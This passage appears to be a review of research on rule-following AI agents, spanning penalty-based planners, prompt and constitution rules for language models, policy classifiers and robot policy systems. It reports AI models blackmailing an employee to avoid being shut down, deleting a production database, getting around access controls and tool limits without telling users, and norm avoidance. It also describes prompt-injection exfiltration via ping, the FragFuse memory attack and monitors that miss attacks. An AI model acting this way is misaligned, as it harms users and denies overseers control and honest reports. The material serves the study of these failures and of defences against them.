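The definitions are less certain when an agent does several things at once. Tummala and Inclezan call a combined action non-compliant only if the policy forbids every part of it, so a car that signals lawfully while turning illegally would fit none of the three cases. Meyer and Inclezan call a combined action non-compliant if the policy forbids any part of it, which is closer to ordinary usage.

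### From judging actions to planning them

Gelfond and Lobo's definitions suit an observer who reviews what agents have done. Meyer and Inclezan adapted them for an agent that is choosing its next actions. The person in charge of the agent sets a behaviour mode that determines how strictly it must comply with the policy. A "paranoid" agent takes only actions that the policy explicitly permits. A "best effort" agent prefers those, falls back on actions that the policy doesn't mention, and breaks a rule only if it can't reach its goal otherwise. A "utilitarian" agent ignores the policy.

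In their example, an agent called Alice crosses an office to greet Bob. On the way she sees that he is busy, and the policy permits greeting a busy person only after a knock on the door. The utilitarian agent walks in and greets him. The paranoid and best-effort agents make a new plan that includes the knock. If Bob is also Alice's supervisor, the policy forbids her to greet him while he is busy. The paranoid agent waits for the situation to change, while the best-effort agent greets him anyway.

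Harders and Inclezan reduced the choice to three modes in 2023. A safe agent looks for the plan with the highest share of explicitly permitted actions, even if it is longer. A normal agent looks for the shortest plan and uses explicit permission to decide between plans of equal length. Neither takes a forbidden action. A risky agent takes the shortest plan and disregards the policy, although it doesn't try to break rules.

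### Adding up penalties on the road

The risky mode treats all violations alike, so an agent that has to break one rule has no reason to avoid breaking others. Tummala and Inclezan therefore gave each prohibition and obligation a penalty. On their map of 14 locations, the car gets 3 points for entering a no-entry street, running a red light or failing to stop for pedestrians, and 2 points for rolling past a stop sign. Speeding adds 1 point if the car is less than 10 mph over the limit, 2 points at 10 to 19 mph over, and 3 points at 20 mph or more over.

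They describe three plans for driving from location 6 to location 1. The sums below follow from their penalties, assuming the car breaks no other rules.

| Plan | Violations | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Through 5, 4 and 3, without stopping for pedestrians | Pedestrians (3), and a red light (3) if the light is red | 3 or 6 |
| Through 8, 7 and 2, with the last stretch at 65 mph in a 45 mph zone | No-entry street (3), speeding (3) | 6 |
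| Through 8, 7 and 2, with the last stretch at 45 mph | No-entry street (3) | 3 |

All three plans take four steps, so a risky agent could pick any of them. Safe and normal agents reject all three. They could still take the route through 5, 4 and 3 if they stopped for the pedestrians and any red light, which would make the plan longer.

Penalties rule out the needless speeding, but a three-point scale is too coarse. If the light is green, driving past pedestrians without stopping carries a penalty of 3 points, the same as entering a no-entry street. Tummala and Inclezan recognised this and raised the penalty to 50 for violations that could harm people, which here means breaking the rules about pedestrians and stopped school buses. They also added a constraint that rejects any plan with such a violation.

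They also replaced the older modes with two settings, which decide whether time or penalties come first. For a trip from location 6 to location 10, with a school bus stopped on one of the roads, the two settings produce these plans:

| | Emergency: time first | Non-emergency: penalties first |
|---|---|---|
| Route | 6, 8, 7, 9, 10 | 6, 11, 12, 14, 13, 10 |
| Violations | One no-entry street, speeding on all four stretches | None, because the car waits at 14 for the bus |
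| Points | 5 × 3 = 15 | 0 |
| Time units | 10 + 5 + 10 + 5 = 30 | 15 + 5 + 15 + 2 + 15 + 15 = 67 |

In an emergency, penalties only decide between equally fast plans, so the car would accept any number of ordinary violations to save one unit of time. Outside an emergency, the car can still break a rule if every available plan does. It then takes the plan with the fewest penalty points, whereas a normal agent under the older scheme would find no acceptable plan.

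### What the experiments measured

Tummala and Inclezan compared their planner with Harders and Inclezan's in two simulated domains. In the traffic domain, the planner chooses a route and a speed for each stretch of it. In the rooms domain, an agent crosses a building with locked doors, fires and contamination, under rules such as using a key before a badge.

| Average planning time in seconds | With penalties | With penalties, improved version | Older planner |
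|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms, 14 scenarios | 0.15–0.42 | not reported | 2.3–3.4 |
| Traffic with 6 speeds, 10 scenarios | 3.6–5.5 | 2.6–3.4 | 0.6–1.8 |
| Traffic with 11 speeds, 3 scenarios | 12.6–18.6 | 4.5–6.0 | 0.6–1.2 |

In all the room scenarios, both planners found plans of the same length, and the new one found them faster, probably because it compares simpler quantities. In traffic, the new planner was slower but chose more sensible speeds. The older normal agent sometimes drove at 5 mph in a 25 mph zone, because it counted steps and ignored how long they took. The older risky agent found shorter plans than the new emergency setting in six of the 13 traffic scenarios, because it didn't stop for pedestrians or school buses.

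These results show that the planner can account for penalties, but only on very small maps. Planning time rose with each additional speed the planner could choose. The improved version saves time by skipping rules about actions the car can't physically perform at that moment, but it still takes several seconds. A monitor such as FORGE is far faster because it checks one proposed action instead of searching for a plan.

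Penalties also help people find out why an agent acted as it did. In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Merhout and Inclezan (2026) built a hospital nurse scheduler with 20 policies. If a manager asks why Howard did not get the day shift on 8 February, the program forces that assignment, solves the problem again and reports which penalties appear. In this case another nurse, Yanni, would lose her preferred shift. Nine of 12 people surveyed said this explanation made sense straight away, but five wanted more information. The explanation also overstates the search result by claiming that all possible schedules would break a policy, although the program had stopped at a time limit and had not ruled out the others. A note added that other schedules might break different policies.

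### Changing the mode during a task

A controller may not know at the start how strictly an agent should follow its rules. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) describes a system that lets the controller change the agent's behaviour mode while a plan is under way. In the simulation, a mining robot moves around a grid of nine squares and has to collect gold, silver and iron in that order. In safe mode it may enter only low-risk squares, and in normal mode it may also enter medium-risk ones. In risky mode it ignores both the danger and the required order.

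In one scenario, the robot needs 14 actions in safe mode, 12 in normal mode and 7 in risky mode. It needs 10 if it starts in safe mode and the controller switches it to normal mode after it collects the gold and to risky mode after it collects the silver. After each switch, the planner keeps a record of what has happened and makes a new plan from that point. It judges earlier actions by the mode in force at the time. Meyer and Inclezan had earlier treated all past actions as compliant, so that an agent forced into a violation could return to compliance.

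The robot's plans don't account for a possible change of mode, so Glaze and Inclezan divided its task into subgoals. If the silver is in a medium-risk square, a robot in safe mode collects the gold and then waits. The controller can then decide whether the silver is worth the risk.

Each change of mode requires a new search. In the rooms domain, planning under one mode took about 7 to 10 seconds on average, and planning with one change took 13 to 16 seconds. Six people who tried the software gave it the highest possible score for how easy it was to change modes, but the study did not test whether they would choose a suitable mode in a real emergency.

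### Why anyone would model disobedience

Most research on norm-aware agents aims at compliance. Tummala and Inclezan argue for studying violations as well, partly because an agent in a rescue may be unable to reach its goal without breaking a rule, and should then break the least important one. Kampik and colleagues describe a doctor's agent that holds a vaccine dose about to expire. The rules forbid giving the dose to the doctor's close relatives, but the agent may conclude that wasting it would be worse, and prepare a defence in case somebody proposes a sanction.

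The other reason is to test a policy on simulated people before it applies to real ones. People break rules, often while trying to keep the penalty low. A city could simulate drivers with different attitudes under proposed traffic rules and look for places where they benefit from speeding. If many cut through the same no-entry street, the city could redesign the junction or raise the fine.

The realism of such a simulation depends on how accurately it models people. Tummala and Inclezan's simulated drivers know every rule and penalty, find the best plan by exhaustive search and are penalized for every violation. Real drivers also consider how likely they are to get caught, which Kampik and colleagues include among the factors a norm-aware agent weighs. The experiments compared planners only with each other, so they can't establish whether the simulated violations resemble those of human drivers.

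### Does a rule still bind an agent that can weigh it?

The main objection to such agents is that they don't guarantee compliance. If an agent can weigh a rule against its goal, it will break the rule whenever the goal weighs more, and in the emergency setting saving time always outweighs the rule. Penalties also bring back a problem that written rules were supposed to reduce, because someone has to quantify how much each violation matters instead of stating what the agent must not do.

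An emergency scenario in Tummala and Inclezan's paper shows how easily speed and penalty values can be set badly. The car drives at 85 mph in a 25 mph zone towards pedestrians crossing at location 5, stops for them, and continues at 45 mph in a 15 mph zone. Driving the first stretch at 65 mph would have scored no better, because the planner treats all speeds above 55 mph as equally fast and the penalty stops rising at 20 mph over the limit. The constraint against harming people did not prevent this, because it covers failing to stop but not approaching a crossing at 85 mph.

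The hospital penalties have a similar flaw. Leaving a shift one nurse short adds 6 points and ignoring one nurse's preference adds 3, so three ignored preferences are penalized more than an understaffed night shift, which is probably not what a hospital would want. A very large penalty doesn't solve this by itself. Even at 50 points, one failure to stop for pedestrians is penalized less than 17 violations at 3 points each, so Tummala and Inclezan needed the separate constraint. They leave the choice of penalty values to experts in ethics and traffic regulation.

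Agents trained by reinforcement learning have the same difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) keeps punishments for violations in a separate reward function from the task reward. This makes the trade-off visible, but the designer still has to choose the size of the penalty and how to balance the two rewards. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a further risk, norm avoidance, in which an agent makes a norm inapplicable instead of complying with it. For example, if a speed limit has an exception for emergencies, an agent could learn to cause emergencies. The proposed remedy is to record whether the agent caused the exception and count that against it.

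### Planning within fixed limits

The objection rules out relying on the agent's judgement alone, but an organisation can combine judgement with enforcement. The agent uses the policy to find a good plan, and a monitor outside the agent blocks the few actions that nobody wants left to the agent's judgement. Singh's design takes this approach, with a filter inside each agent that checks its proposed actions against the norms and a shared system that separately refuses unauthorised interactions. Singh supports the design with worked scenarios but does not measure its performance.

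Knowing the rules helps an agent even when a monitor can block its actions. In the ActPlane experiments, agents complied far more often when a refusal came with a reason, and an agent that had the policy from the start could avoid many refusals. The monitor also makes mistakes in the penalties less dangerous, because the penalties only rank plans the monitor allows. A monitor that refused any speed more than 20 mph over the limit would have stopped the car from approaching the crossing at 85 mph.

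With this combination, people have to choose which rules the monitor enforces absolutely, since it will also block justified violations of those rules. They also have to prevent the agent from choosing its own mode, because it could declare an emergency whenever a rule got in its way. The human controller sets the mode in both Tummala and Inclezan's framework and Glaze and Inclezan's.

All these planners count penalties because programmers built them to. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that research on norms for software agents generally assumes a designed mechanism like this, but that the mechanisms at work in language models may be unknown. In an experiment described in *PAVE* (2026), agents could join an institution that punished free-riders or one without enforcement, and their choices differed by model. Agents running on GPT-4o joined the institution with sanctions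 and cooperated, while those running on models tuned for reasoning systematically chose the one without enforcement and exploited it.

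## Written rules for language models, in prompts and in training

Tummala and Inclezan's self-driving car gets its traffic rules in a logical notation, and a solver works out what they imply. A language model can instead be given rules in ordinary English, which are far easier to write but harder to classify as external or built-in. A rule in a prompt is external in the sense that anyone with access to the prompt can change it within seconds. However, the model has to interpret the rule as well as obey it, so the agent is its own decision point and enforcement point. If a developer instead trains the rule into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, the rule is hard-coded and changing it takes more training.

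Suppose a company wants its programming agent to leave the production database alone, meaning the live one that customers depend on. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, describes an incident in which an agent had clear instructions not to make any changes and deleted a production database anyway. A written rule can reach a language model in four ways:

| | What people edit | When the edit takes effect | How people measure adherence |
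|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt or instruction file | Text that the model receives along with its task | The next time a program sends the text to the model | Benchmark tasks with a written policy |
| Model specification or constitution | The developer's document on how its models should behave | Once the developer has used the new text in training | Questions about the document, and test conversations |
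| Training on the rule | The examples and documents in the training data | When customers get the retrained model | Staged dilemmas and broader audits |
| Separate classifier | A policy that a second model reads | With the next item it checks | Agreement with people's verdicts |

### Prompts and instruction files

A system prompt is text that a company places ahead of a user's conversation with a model. Programming agents also read project instruction files, which developers keep beside the code. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has a file called SOUL.md that gives the agent's name, tone and hard limits, such as never sharing private information.

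An administrator adds "Never change the production database" to an agent's instruction file. When the next session starts, the agent's software puts that sentence into the model's input, together with the user's request and any documents the agent opens. The sentence changes how likely the model is to produce different outputs, but no component compares the finished command with the sentence. If the model writes a command that deletes the database, the software runs it unless a separate check blocks it.

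The model can usually recognise a change to a database however the command is worded, so the administrator didn't need an ontology or a list of forbidden commands. But the model receives the administrator's rule in the same stream of text as everything else it reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) identifies this mixing of trusted instructions with untrusted data as a basic weakness of language models. Developers have tried marking which parts are instructions, but persistent attackers have consistently got past the markings. A web page that falsely announces the end of the database freeze could therefore lead the model to break the administrator's rule.

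Researchers measure adherence by giving a model a written policy and a set of tasks, and their scoring method affects what they find. τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, which Palumbo and colleagues used to test FORGE, mainly score the final state of the database. SOPBench instead translates written procedures into program code and checks whether an agent's tool calls follow the same steps. In one procedure, the agent must verify that a user is at least 16 and has passed a knowledge test before it schedules a driving test. SOPBench can catch an agent that skips the age check even if the user is 40.

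A third benchmark, IH-Benchmark, covers conflicts between the system prompt and the user. Baracaldo cites it as evidence that current models don't reliably give the system prompt priority, which they must do if an administrator's rule is to hold when a user tries to override it.

How often models break a written rule depends heavily on the situation. In the FORGE experiments, agents without the monitor broke the retailer's rule about verifying customers first in about 1% of runs, while the agent under attack leaked secrets every time. Each figure covers a single rule, so neither is a general rate.

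Ordinary errors can also lead an agent to overstep its limits. In a 2026 study that Baracaldo cites, Jha, Triedman and colleagues simulated harmless errors, such as a missing file. In 64.7% of the runs where an agent met such an error, it went on to do something dangerous, such as exploring systems without authorisation or getting around access controls. In more than half of these cases, it never told the user. The study counted dangerous actions, not breaches of a written policy, but its results suggest that a benchmark whose tools always work will understate how often agents overstep.

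### Why a prompt does not enforce a rule

Baracaldo calls a rule in a prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement, because the company is only asking the model to comply. The argument depends on matching rules to the mechanisms that enforce them. Rules can be strict, such as "remove social security numbers", or fuzzy, such as "don't flatter the user". A hard mechanism, such as access control, gives a predictable verdict and some guarantee that it takes effect, while a soft mechanism relies on a model's judgement and provides no guarantees.

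Nobody knows how to write a program that reliably recognises flattery, so a fuzzy rule against it has to rely on a soft mechanism. The database rule is strict, and the company can enforce it by withholding the agent's permission to change anything on the production server. If the company relies on a sentence in a prompt instead, it has chosen weak protection when strong protection was available. Baracaldo thinks companies make this choice because prompts are convenient. People can put any rule into a prompt, and the model will at least seem to follow it.

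Companies sometimes respond to a failure by wording the instruction more forcefully. In Baracaldo's view this doesn't add a second layer of defence, because the rule still depends on the model that might fail. If the model misreads the task or follows instructions planted by an attacker, the same failure can make it ignore the rule. Training can make such failures rarer, but it doesn't add a second layer either.

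In an attack called FragFuse, the attacker breaks a forbidden request into pieces and hides them among harmless material in the agent's long-term memory. The attack defeated access rules in the prompts of four agents, as well as GuardAgent, AGrail and ShieldAgent, which use language models to supervise an agent. A company therefore can't solve the problem just by giving the rule to another model.

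Although the argument shows that a prompt gives no guarantee, prompts may still have a considerable effect, and Baracaldo accepts that they can guide an agent towards suitable plans. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly argues that a well-behaved model reduces the burden on other defences, but that security must not rest on the model's behaviour alone.

Hard mechanisms also have gaps. Claude Code used to ask for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its developers let the network command `ping` run without approval. An attacker who had hidden instructions in a code file could use `ping` to smuggle out passwords and keys. The check worked as written, but the developers had overlooked this way of sending data.

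### Specifications and constitutions

Model developers also write rules for their models, and these apply to every customer's agents. OpenAI published its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times since. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026.

The Model Spec sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds an application on the model, then those of the user. Some of OpenAI's rules are fixed, and others are defaults that developers or users may change. Much of the document is therefore a meta-policy, a set of rules about which other rules prevail. Anthropic's constitution relies more on explanation. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one against helping to create biological weapons, but on most matters it describes what Claude should consider and why, and leaves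 Claude to weigh the considerations.

Publishing a new version of such a document doesn't change existing models. The developer first has to use the text in training, for example to generate training examples or to grade a model's answers. Until then, customers can read the new version, but their agents run on models trained with the old one. Customers also can't edit these documents. A hospital's safety officer can rewrite a KAoS policy for the hospital's robots, but with a language model the officer can change only the behaviour that the developer lets customers adjust.

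A published constitution shows how the developer intends a model to behave. Without one, a user who gets an unwelcome answer can't tell whether the company wanted that answer or the training went wrong. But finding out what the model learned from the constitution requires testing the model.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) asked experimental models factual questions about the constitution and open-ended questions about values, and put them in situations that encouraged misbehaviour. Models that recalled more of the constitution generally answered the open-ended questions better and misbehaved less often. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had absorbed some of the content as well as memorising it, though training on more text might also improve a model's results on every test.

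They also found that models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released to customers. A model can evidently learn what a document requires of "Claude" without fully applying the description to itself.

### What training on principles carried over

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to correct a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. The failure appeared in staged tests that give an agent a strong goal and an unethical way to pursue it. In one test, the agent reads company e-mails and learns that an employee is having an affair and is about to wipe the agent. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless the employee cancelled the wipe.

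At that time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of conversations without tool use. Kutasov and colleagues think that in an unfamiliar setting with e-mails and tools, the model reverted to what it had learned in pretraining, from text that included many stories about dangerous AI systems. In line with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

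The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on thousands of dilemmas much like those in the tests, using only examples where the AI did the right thing. This helped surprisingly little. Examples where the AI also explained its values worked much better, and so did a much smaller set where the AI faced no dilemma itself but advised a person who did. The misbehaviour rate is an average over three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

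| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI acts well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI acts well and explains its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same kind of data, but more of it | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

To produce the better explanations, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions to the system prompt while Claude was writing the examples. For instance, they asked it to be open about its uncertainty and to leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the instructions before training on the examples. The instructions were editable text in the prompt, but training put their effect into the model's weights, where nobody can edit it directly.

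The constitution had a similar role in the advice data. Claude drafted a reply to each imaginary user, then reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit it. Without the rereading and rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, almost as high as with no added training, so the topic of the conversations had little effect by itself. Leaving out this step removed both the constitution and the second draft, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from each.

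In separate experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI characters behave admirably. None of these texts dealt with the test scenarios, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Documents taught the constitution's content better than question-and-answer conversations did, perhaps because models acquire most of their factual knowledge from documents.

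Training on the tests themselves can produce a good score that makes a problem look solved when it isn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on imitation dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them.

These results are good evidence that training on principles generalises further than training on examples of correct behaviour, but they come from a limited set of tests on one company's models, mostly small and medium-sized ones. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that the method won't stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating. They measured how well models learn principles, but editing a rule also requires the model to drop the old version. Developers can try to remove a learned behaviour with unlearning techniques, but Baracaldo notes that none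 comes with a guarantee.

### Where trained rules fall short

A set of examples never fully determines the rule behind it. A model trained on a thousand cases in which an agent refuses to delete customer records might learn never to delete anything, to protect customers' interests, or to refuse any request that mentions customers. All three rules fit the examples but lead to different behaviour when the agent is asked to cancel a customer's duplicate order. To address this, Anthropic researchers have proposed model spec midtraining, an extra stage before the usual training on examples, meant to shape what the model learns from them.

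The problem persisted at the end of 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the gains that Kutasov and colleagues measured, because principles that carry over from advice to blackmail can still fail to carry over to other situations. At present, developers can find out whether they do only by testing.

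Testing whether a model considered a rule is also getting harder. People often check by reading the reasoning the model writes down before it acts. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An engine such as AgenticRei's can record which policy it applied to each action, but a model that doesn't write out its reasoning leaves no such record, whether it follows the rule or ignores it.

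Claude has taken unwanted actions outside staged tests, during Anthropic's own use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers these actions much less severe than the cases, disclosed earlier that year, in which its models broke into outside systems during security tests.

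In most of these cases Claude tried to get around an obstacle when it should have stopped, so neither its training nor its instructions had made it respect limits reliably. But Claude also got past some restrictions in software, so the cases are evidence against relying on incomplete barriers as well as on trained rules. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a hard control that doesn't depend on Claude's judgement.

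### A second model that reads the policy

A company can also give the written rule to a separate model that only judges whether something complies. Traditional classifiers of this kind learn a fixed set of categories from labelled examples, so changing the rule requires new labels and more training. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, a developer supplies a policy in prose together with the item to check, and the model returns a verdict and its reasoning. The developer can then change the rule by rewriting the policy, without retraining the model.

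For the database, the policy could define what counts as a change to production data. The agent's software would send each proposed command to the classifier and run it only if the classifier classified it as allowed. This restores some of the separation that a prompt lacks, because the agent no longer judges its own commands. The classifier is the decision point, and the surrounding software still has to act as the enforcement point.

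Developers test such a classifier by comparing its verdicts with those of people who know the policy. OpenAI made its test stricter by giving the model several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if every verdict was right. It also acknowledged that a traditional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can be more accurate on complex risks, and that a model that reasons about each item is slow and expensive to run. An editable policy is therefore most useful when the rule is new or changes often, because labelled examples are scarce.

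The verdict still depends on how the reviewing model interprets the policy. Even when given Sistla and colleagues' policy, the reviewing model in Claude Code missed about one attack in nine. That is useful protection for an agent that would otherwise have none, but poor protection for a production database, where an attacker can keep trying and one success may be enough.

Some of these systems also keep traces of old rules. To judge a new plan, ShieldAgent retrieves similar workflows it has stored as safe. As Baracaldo points out, one of those workflows may belong to an employee who has since left the company and lost all access. If an administrator updates the policy without clearing the memory, ShieldAgent can still retrieve workflows stored under the old policy. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for controlling conversations with models, applies the policy that most closely resembles the user's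 request, so unusual wording could bring up the wrong one.

Another approach, used in a system called Conseca, is to have a language model write a policy for each task and deterministic software enforce it. An attacker can't override the enforcement with persuasive text, but the policy itself may allow too much. How to verify that a formal policy captures what people meant in ordinary language is an open problem, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*.

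### Norms that no action check can cover

The database rule suits hard enforcement because software can recognise the type of command that causes the harm. Many norms don't suit it. A lie and an honest answer are both ordinary messages, as are a tactful refusal and a rude one, so an enforcement point that checks only the tool, the sender and the recipient can't distinguish them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues strongly for enforcement outside the model, but it explicitly leaves aside how to rid models of flattery, false statements and deception.

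Such norms can matter as much as rules about database access. Baracaldo compares the deleted database with cases in which conversations with chatbots drew people into delusions and endangered lives. No access rule would have prevented those conversations, since the users were allowed to talk to the chatbot and it was allowed to answer. Baracaldo considers soft enforcement the best option at present for a norm such as "don't encourage delusions", and thinks doing without it would be far worse.

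Rules written in prose also cover situations that their writers didn't foresee. Suppose that during the database freeze the programming agent discovers a fault that is destroying customers' orders. A permission system would still block changes to the database, so the agent couldn't stop the fault. An agent that understands why the freeze exists can at least work out that the administrator would want to hear about the fault immediately. Kutasov and colleagues' experiments give this argument some support, because their models behaved better in dilemmas that the constitution doesn't mention.

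But the same agent might decide that the administrator would surely approve of a quick repair, and make the change itself. As with the self-driving car, the company can keep the agent's judgement within fixed limits by explaining the freeze and naming a contact in the instruction file, and by setting the server to reject any change.

Rules about tools and recipients can't prevent blackmail. The agent in Kutasov and colleagues' scenario was supposed to read e-mails and send replies, so such a rule would have allowed the threat along with its other e-mails. To stop the threat, a model has to interpret the message's content, either the model that writes it or another that reads it before it is sent.

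## External rules for robots

A monitor can check the text of an agent's e-mail, but a command to a robot's motors contains only wheel speeds or joint angles, with no reference to the ward, patient or forbidden zone that a rule might mention. Applying an external rule to a robot therefore requires connecting the rule's words to the robot's movements. For KAoS, programmers built that connection by hand for each make of robot. Researchers now also use language models to interpret the rules, which takes less preparation but introduces errors.

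### From the policy store to the wheels

Johnson and colleagues extended the KAoS ontology with classes of robot and the parts they may have, such as a camera, a sonar or a mobile base. KAoS defines standard commands for each part, and a thin translation layer for each make of robot turns these commands into calls to the manufacturer's software. Once a robot has this layer, operators can apply new policies to the robot without changing it again. Several research robots had such a layer by 2006, including the Pioneer and the ER-1.

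If an operator forbids robots to enter a loading bay, KAoS stores the policy centrally and sends a copy to each robot's platform, where a component called the Guard checks requests locally. People and planning programs send movement requests in the shared vocabulary. If a current policy concerns moving, the Guard compares the request with it, which causes KAoS's delay of about ten milliseconds. If no current policy concerns a request, it goes through without this comparison.

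This selective screening keeps the robot responsive, but the operator has to name the right action. A ban on driving into the bay does not stop a robot from reaching into it with an arm. The Guard also checks only requests that pass through the shared interface, so code that calls the manufacturer's software directly would bypass it, much as a raw network connection bypasses FORGE.

### A failed photograph and a forbidden zone

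For a NASA project on teamwork between people and robots, Johnson and colleagues staged a Mars exploration scenario with an astronaut and two robots. The astronaut asked one robot to take a picture of him, but it was too far away, and a policy prohibited it from moving because of an earlier task. The photography task failed because it required the robot to move, even though no rule mentioned photography.

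The failure obliged the robot to notify the astronaut and, after checking that he agreed, to try to delegate the picture to another robot able to take it. The other robot accepted the task and beeped before it moved, as another policy required. The robots' own software needed only routines for moving, beeping and taking a picture. The operator had written all the rules about teamwork outside that software.

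In the naval scenario, one person and four Pioneer robots looked for a clear lane for an amphibious landing. A robot that could not classify an object had to ask for help. If the robots lost radio contact, the network software could move them to restore it, but a policy required the supervisor's approval because robots that suddenly left their search might cause alarm. After the robots had found a lane and started back, the operator declared a staging area for the landing craft off limits, and the robots drove around it.

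Johnson and colleagues write that the policy infrastructure handled this change completely, outside the robots' own software. But a Guard that could only refuse moves would have left the robots standing at the edge of the zone. Some planner must have taken the zone into account to find a way around it, so the detour is better evidence for policy-aware planning than for blocking alone.

Both demonstrations showed that people could impose new rules on real robots during a task without reprogramming them. Nobody ran the same missions without KAoS, so the demonstrations don't show whether the policies made the robots safer or the operator's work easier. Johnson and colleagues also don't report the number of trials, the failure rate or the operator's workload. A useful experiment would give one group of operators KAoS and another ordinary robot settings, then measure how long each group took to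 close off the staging area and count how often a robot entered it.

### Which rule would have stopped the aircraft?

Johnson and colleagues based their case for an outside check partly on the aircraft that taxied at 155 knots, but accident records complicate that example. The aircraft was a Global Hawk, an American military surveillance aircraft that follows a programmed plan from take-off to landing. On 6 December 1999, it cut short a mission because of a temperature problem in its electronics compartment, and landed safely. The crew then commanded it to taxi, not knowing that a bug in the planning software had put a speed of 155 knots into the mission plan (Williams, 2004, *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*). The aircraft went too fast to make a turn and ran off the runway, and its nose gear collapsed.

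*Innovative Development*, a RAND study of the test programme, adds that air traffic had forced the aircraft onto a secondary contingency plan. Nobody had validated that plan's taxi commands, which had the aircraft accelerate and turn right as it would after take-off.

A policy that no aircraft may taxi faster than 20 knots would have had to be enforced between the mission plan and the aircraft's controls, where the 155-knot speed appeared. An enforcement point at the crew's console would have let the command through, because "begin taxiing" contained no speed. Enforcing the policy would also have required distinguishing taxiing from a take-off run, which requires high speed. If the enforcement point had relied on the mission plan for that, the faulty plan might have given it the wrong phase of flight as well as the wrong speed. It would have been safer to use an independent fact, such as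 whether controllers had cleared the aircraft for take-off.

The same policy could have checked the plan itself, earlier and with fewer resources. Planners needed three to five weeks to write and validate a mission, and they were overworked. A program could have compared every taxi speed with the limit, including those in contingency plans that people had not checked. Williams also recommends that crews be able to see the intended taxi speed. To enforce this, an obligation could require the aircraft to report the planned speed and wait for the crew to confirm it.

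### Control loops and their settings

Johnson and colleagues left balancing and the avoidance of moving obstacles to the robot's own code because policy checks are too slow for these tasks. A controller that corrects a robot's balance 500 times a second has two milliseconds for each correction. A ten-millisecond policy check by the Guard would take as long as five corrections, and the robot might fall over before it finished.

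A policy can still govern such a loop by setting its parameters. For example, an operator may want a robot to drive fast in open terrain and slowly among trees. The operator can change the speed limit by hand when the robot reaches the trees, or write a policy that sets the limit according to the terrain. The translation layer passes the current limit to the speed controller, which applies it on every cycle without consulting the policy. The ten milliseconds then matter only when the limit changes.

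This arrangement works only if the manufacturer's controller accepts a limit from outside. The controller also keeps using the last limit it received, so if the map wrongly shows open ground, or the message with the new limit gets lost, the robot will enter the trees at full speed. A designer could reduce this danger by making each higher limit expire after a few seconds unless the policy system renews it.

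### Constitutions in plain English

When an interviewer asked roboticists in 2009 about building Isaac Asimov's fictional laws into their machines, they objected that the laws "are in English". KAoS avoids that problem by formally defining every term. Foundation models, which learn from very large collections of text and images, can now apply English rules directly to images from a robot's camera.

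In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind gave a robot a constitution, a list of English rules about safety and the limits of the robot's body. The language model that controlled the robot used the list to criticise its plans. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, point out that people had written this constitution by hand, so it could not cover the many rare situations a robot might meet. They used models to generate the rules instead.

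The method starts with an ordinary picture from a home or office. A model proposes a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a chainsaw to the table, and an image generator makes the change. The model then writes good and bad instructions for a robot in that scene, and a rule against the bad ones, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. Software merges thousands of these rules, leaving out any that repeat or conflict with earlier ones. A model then generates a case in which a rule gives the wrong result and amends the rule to cover it. Asimov's ban on injuring people, for instance, might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

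Sermanet and colleagues tested 339 constitutions on their ASIMOV benchmark. Its evaluation set has 2,273 instructions, drawn from altered images, American hospital reports of injuries, and ethical dilemmas. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether each instruction was acceptable, and the score was its agreement with human judgements. In a second test, they used an "adversary" prompt to tell the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey its constitution.

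| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal prompt | Adversary prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Act as a good person would, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
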